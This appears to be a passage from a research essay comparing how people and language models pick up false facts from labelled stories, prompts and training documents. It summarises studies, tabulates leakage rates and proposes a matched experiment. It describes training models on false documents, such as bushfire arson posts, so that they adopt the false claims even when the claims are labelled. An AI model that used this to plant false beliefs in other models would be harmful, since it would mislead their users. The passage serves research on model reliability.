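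A ceiling on leakage can also hide the effect of a label. The label halves the influence of every document, but after 10,000 documents it removes only 8 percent of the leakage, because the model nearly always adopts the claim even with the label. This may partly explain why telling models that a plausible claim was false did so little to keep them from adopting it in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The ceiling would not hide the effect of a label that kept the model from learning the claim at all, as the instruction to role-play did in their conversations.

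Real training need not follow this formula. In one run, Tian and Rizoiu cut the number of false bushfire passages from 100 to 25, and the model still described arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 when trained on all 100. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a quarter of the passages may produce much more than a quarter of the leakage.

A fairer comparison between people and models would first match how well they learn true facts. Researchers could find how many documents a model needs to learn unlabelled true facts as well as people do from one reading, then use that number of documents for false facts. Giving a person and a model one copy each would be unfair, because a training step on a document is not equivalent to reading it.

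### Open books and long-term memory

A story in a model's prompt is like a book that a reader still has open, because the text and its label are both available when the question is asked. A story seen in training is more like one in long-term memory, because the model has to answer without the text or the label. Gander and colleagues describe a similar difference in people. While reading or watching a story, people can recognize it as fiction from cues such as the title *Fairy Tales* or the sight of a stage, but these cues are usually absent when they remember the story later.

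The open-book comparison lacks human data, because the story experiments normally tested people after they had finished reading. *The SMeL Test* (2025) has a task that would suit both people and models. It gives a model a factual question and one untrustworthy source, identified by its web address, that answers the question. The correct response is to decline to answer. People could do the same task with the page in front of them.

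A prompt also differs from a novel in that it usually contains instructions. A model that repeats a false fact from its prompt may therefore be treating the fact as part of the task. Some people who read a story in an experiment may make the same assumption.

The human and model studies also score leakage differently. Readers taking a quiz have little opportunity to write "the Atlantic, according to the story", so human leakage rates include people who know they are using the story. The fairest model figure to compare with those rates is therefore the 30 percent of responses in which the model tested by Sutradhar and Roger acted on a false fact, whether or not it cited the prompt.

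The comparison between training and long-term memory is weakest on memory for sources. A person may remember the armchair where they read a novel. Slocum and colleagues told some trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. The topic was evidently easy to elicit, but these answers are not evidence that the models retained information about whether the documents were reliable.

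### What the existing figures allow

In this table, "n/c" marks a cell that cannot be compared with the rest of its column.

| Case | Leakage rate | Label effect |
|---|---|---|
| People, college story | 14.9 points | n/c (no label tested) |
| People, history films with accurate texts | At most 50 points | About 0% for a general warning, perhaps 100% for a specific one |
| People, repeated statements marked false | n/c (standard deviations) | 138% |
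| People, retracted warehouse claim | n/c (number of answers) | 8%, or 77% with another cause supplied |
| Prompted models, withdrawn priority (Park and colleagues) | At most 6.9 points after withdrawal | At least 93% |
| Prompted model, false facts (Sutradhar and Roger) | At most 30 points | n/c (no warning tested) |
| Trained models, capitals game (Tian and Rizoiu) | 1.7 to 14.4 points | n/c (no label tested) |
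| Trained models, bushfire posts (Tian and Rizoiu) | 38.9 points | n/c (no label tested) |
| Trained models, documents marked false (Slocum and colleagues) | n/c (unclear answers left out) | Near 0% for plausible claims, more for egregious ones |
| Trained models, role-play conversations (Slocum and colleagues) | n/c (unclear answers left out) | Near 100% |

"At most" means that the study had no neutral baseline to subtract.

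The bushfire row shows how to calculate a leakage rate for a trained model. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a model on the false posts and gave each copy 12 prompts, for 36 answers. Fifteen answers, or 41.7 percent, described arson arrests. Three copies trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36 answers, or 2.8 percent. The leakage rate is 41.7 minus 2.8, or 38.9 percentage points.

This leakage rate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 15 points, because the copies trained on the false posts varied so much. A stricter scoring rule, counting only the seven of 15 answers that gave the posts' figure of 183 arrests, would reduce the rate to 19.4 points or less.

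The row lists no label effect because the researchers tested corrected posts, which replaced the false claim with the true one, whereas a label would have left it in place. Copies trained on the corrected posts had a leakage rate of 5.6 points.

The leakage figures of 38.9 points for models and 14.9 points for people come from different procedures, so they don't show that models leak more than twice as much as people. The college students read each claim about once and judged statements as true or false, while the models trained on 100 passages and wrote free answers.

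The closest match in the table is between two kinds of withdrawn claim. When the user in Park and colleagues' task withdrew one candidate's priority and another candidate had the highest score, at most 6.9 percent of the models' answers kept the original choice, so the withdrawal removed at least 93 percent of the priority's influence. The models could choose by score instead, much as the students who read the warehouse story could blame the petrol-soaked rags. The correction removed 77 percent of the original claim's influence on those students.

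On this measure, the models look slightly better than people. But the leakage rate doesn't count the opposite mistake, rejecting something true, which these models often made when the candidate with priority also had the highest score. Telling five models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy in those cases by only 8.6 points. A fair comparison has to measure both mistakes in people and in models.

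### Whether people would heed the labels that models ignore

The best evidence that models differ from people comes from the documents marked as false. Models absorbed the plausible claims in them even when the notice identified the false parts, whereas specific labels usually keep people from believing false claims, such as those in repeated statements and history films.

Models can also follow advice that they have been told is unreliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, together with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by 3*r* / (1 − *r*). This factor is 1 at 25 percent accuracy, so the models should have ignored the choice, and 0 at 0 percent, so they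 should have ruled the option out. In both cases, the models shifted substantially towards the predictor's choice.

There is also a strong case that some of this leakage is ordinary, because people can also understand a label without using it. General warnings do little to stop readers from picking up false facts from stories, and the warehouse students kept using the paint in their explanations even though they remembered the correction.

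The comparison depends on the kind of label. A model that ignores the word "novel" or a general warning behaves much like the people in the experiments, but one that ignores a notice identifying the particular falsehood differs from most of the human results. The marked documents are therefore the strongest candidate for unusual leakage, though the sheer number of them leaves the question open. People in the comparable experiments saw each labelled statement a few times at most, and nobody knows how well they would resist 40,000 documents.

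The evidence on claims in a prompt is mixed, so we don't yet have good reason to call leakage from prompts unusual in general. The models seem to have handled the useless predictor worse than an attentive reader would, but they stopped using a withdrawn priority more reliably than the students in the warehouse study stopped using the claim about paint.

### A matched experiment

A direct test would use the same short stories, neutral versions and questions for people, prompted models and trained models. Each story would mention several facts, half of them well known and half obscure. The researchers would keep only false answers that people and models gave about equally often without reading the story. They would also include true facts to see whether a label makes people or models reject those too.

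Each story would appear with no label, with the word "fiction", or with a notice identifying its false claims. One group of people would answer with the story in front of them, a second soon after reading it, and a third a week later. The prompted models would have the story in their prompt. The trained models would learn from different numbers of retellings, including the number at which they learned true facts as well as people did. Some copies would then train on unrelated text before answering, as a rough equivalent of the delay for people.

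All participants would answer open questions about the real world, with "I don't know" allowed, and then make a decision that depended on the fact. The researchers would wait until after the decision to ask where each answer had come from. They would score the answers twice, once including all of them and once excluding those that participants attributed to the story.

The experiment could use about 200 people per label. Suppose each person answers 20 questions after misleading versions and 20 after neutral ones, and gives the false answer 25 percent of the time after the misleading versions and 10 percent after the neutral ones, a leakage rate of 15 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two labels' leakage rates would be about 1.2 points. The label's effect, as a percentage of the 15-point leakage rate, could then be measured to within about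 16 percentage points either way. For the models, the experiment would require several separately trained copies per label, because the bushfire results varied so much between runs.

The researchers should fix the standard for "unusual" before collecting any data. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they are large enough to matter:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The notice identifying false claims has a label effect at least 25 percentage points smaller in trained models than in people, at the matched dose | Unusual |
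| Prompted models have a leakage rate at least 10 points above open-book readers, with the notice in view | Unusual |
| A label reduces leakage in people but increases it in models | Unusual |
| The word "fiction" has little effect on either | Ordinary |
| Stories mislead both about facts they already knew | Ordinary |
| Models resist false claims better than people but reject many more true ones | Unusual, but not as leakage |

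A difference between people and models would count only if it was larger than its margin of error and appeared in several models. If trained models did worse than people only after seeing the text far more often than people did, the result would be stronger evidence about heavy repetition than about labels. The researchers would then need to give people more readings too, to see whether labels also become less effective for them.
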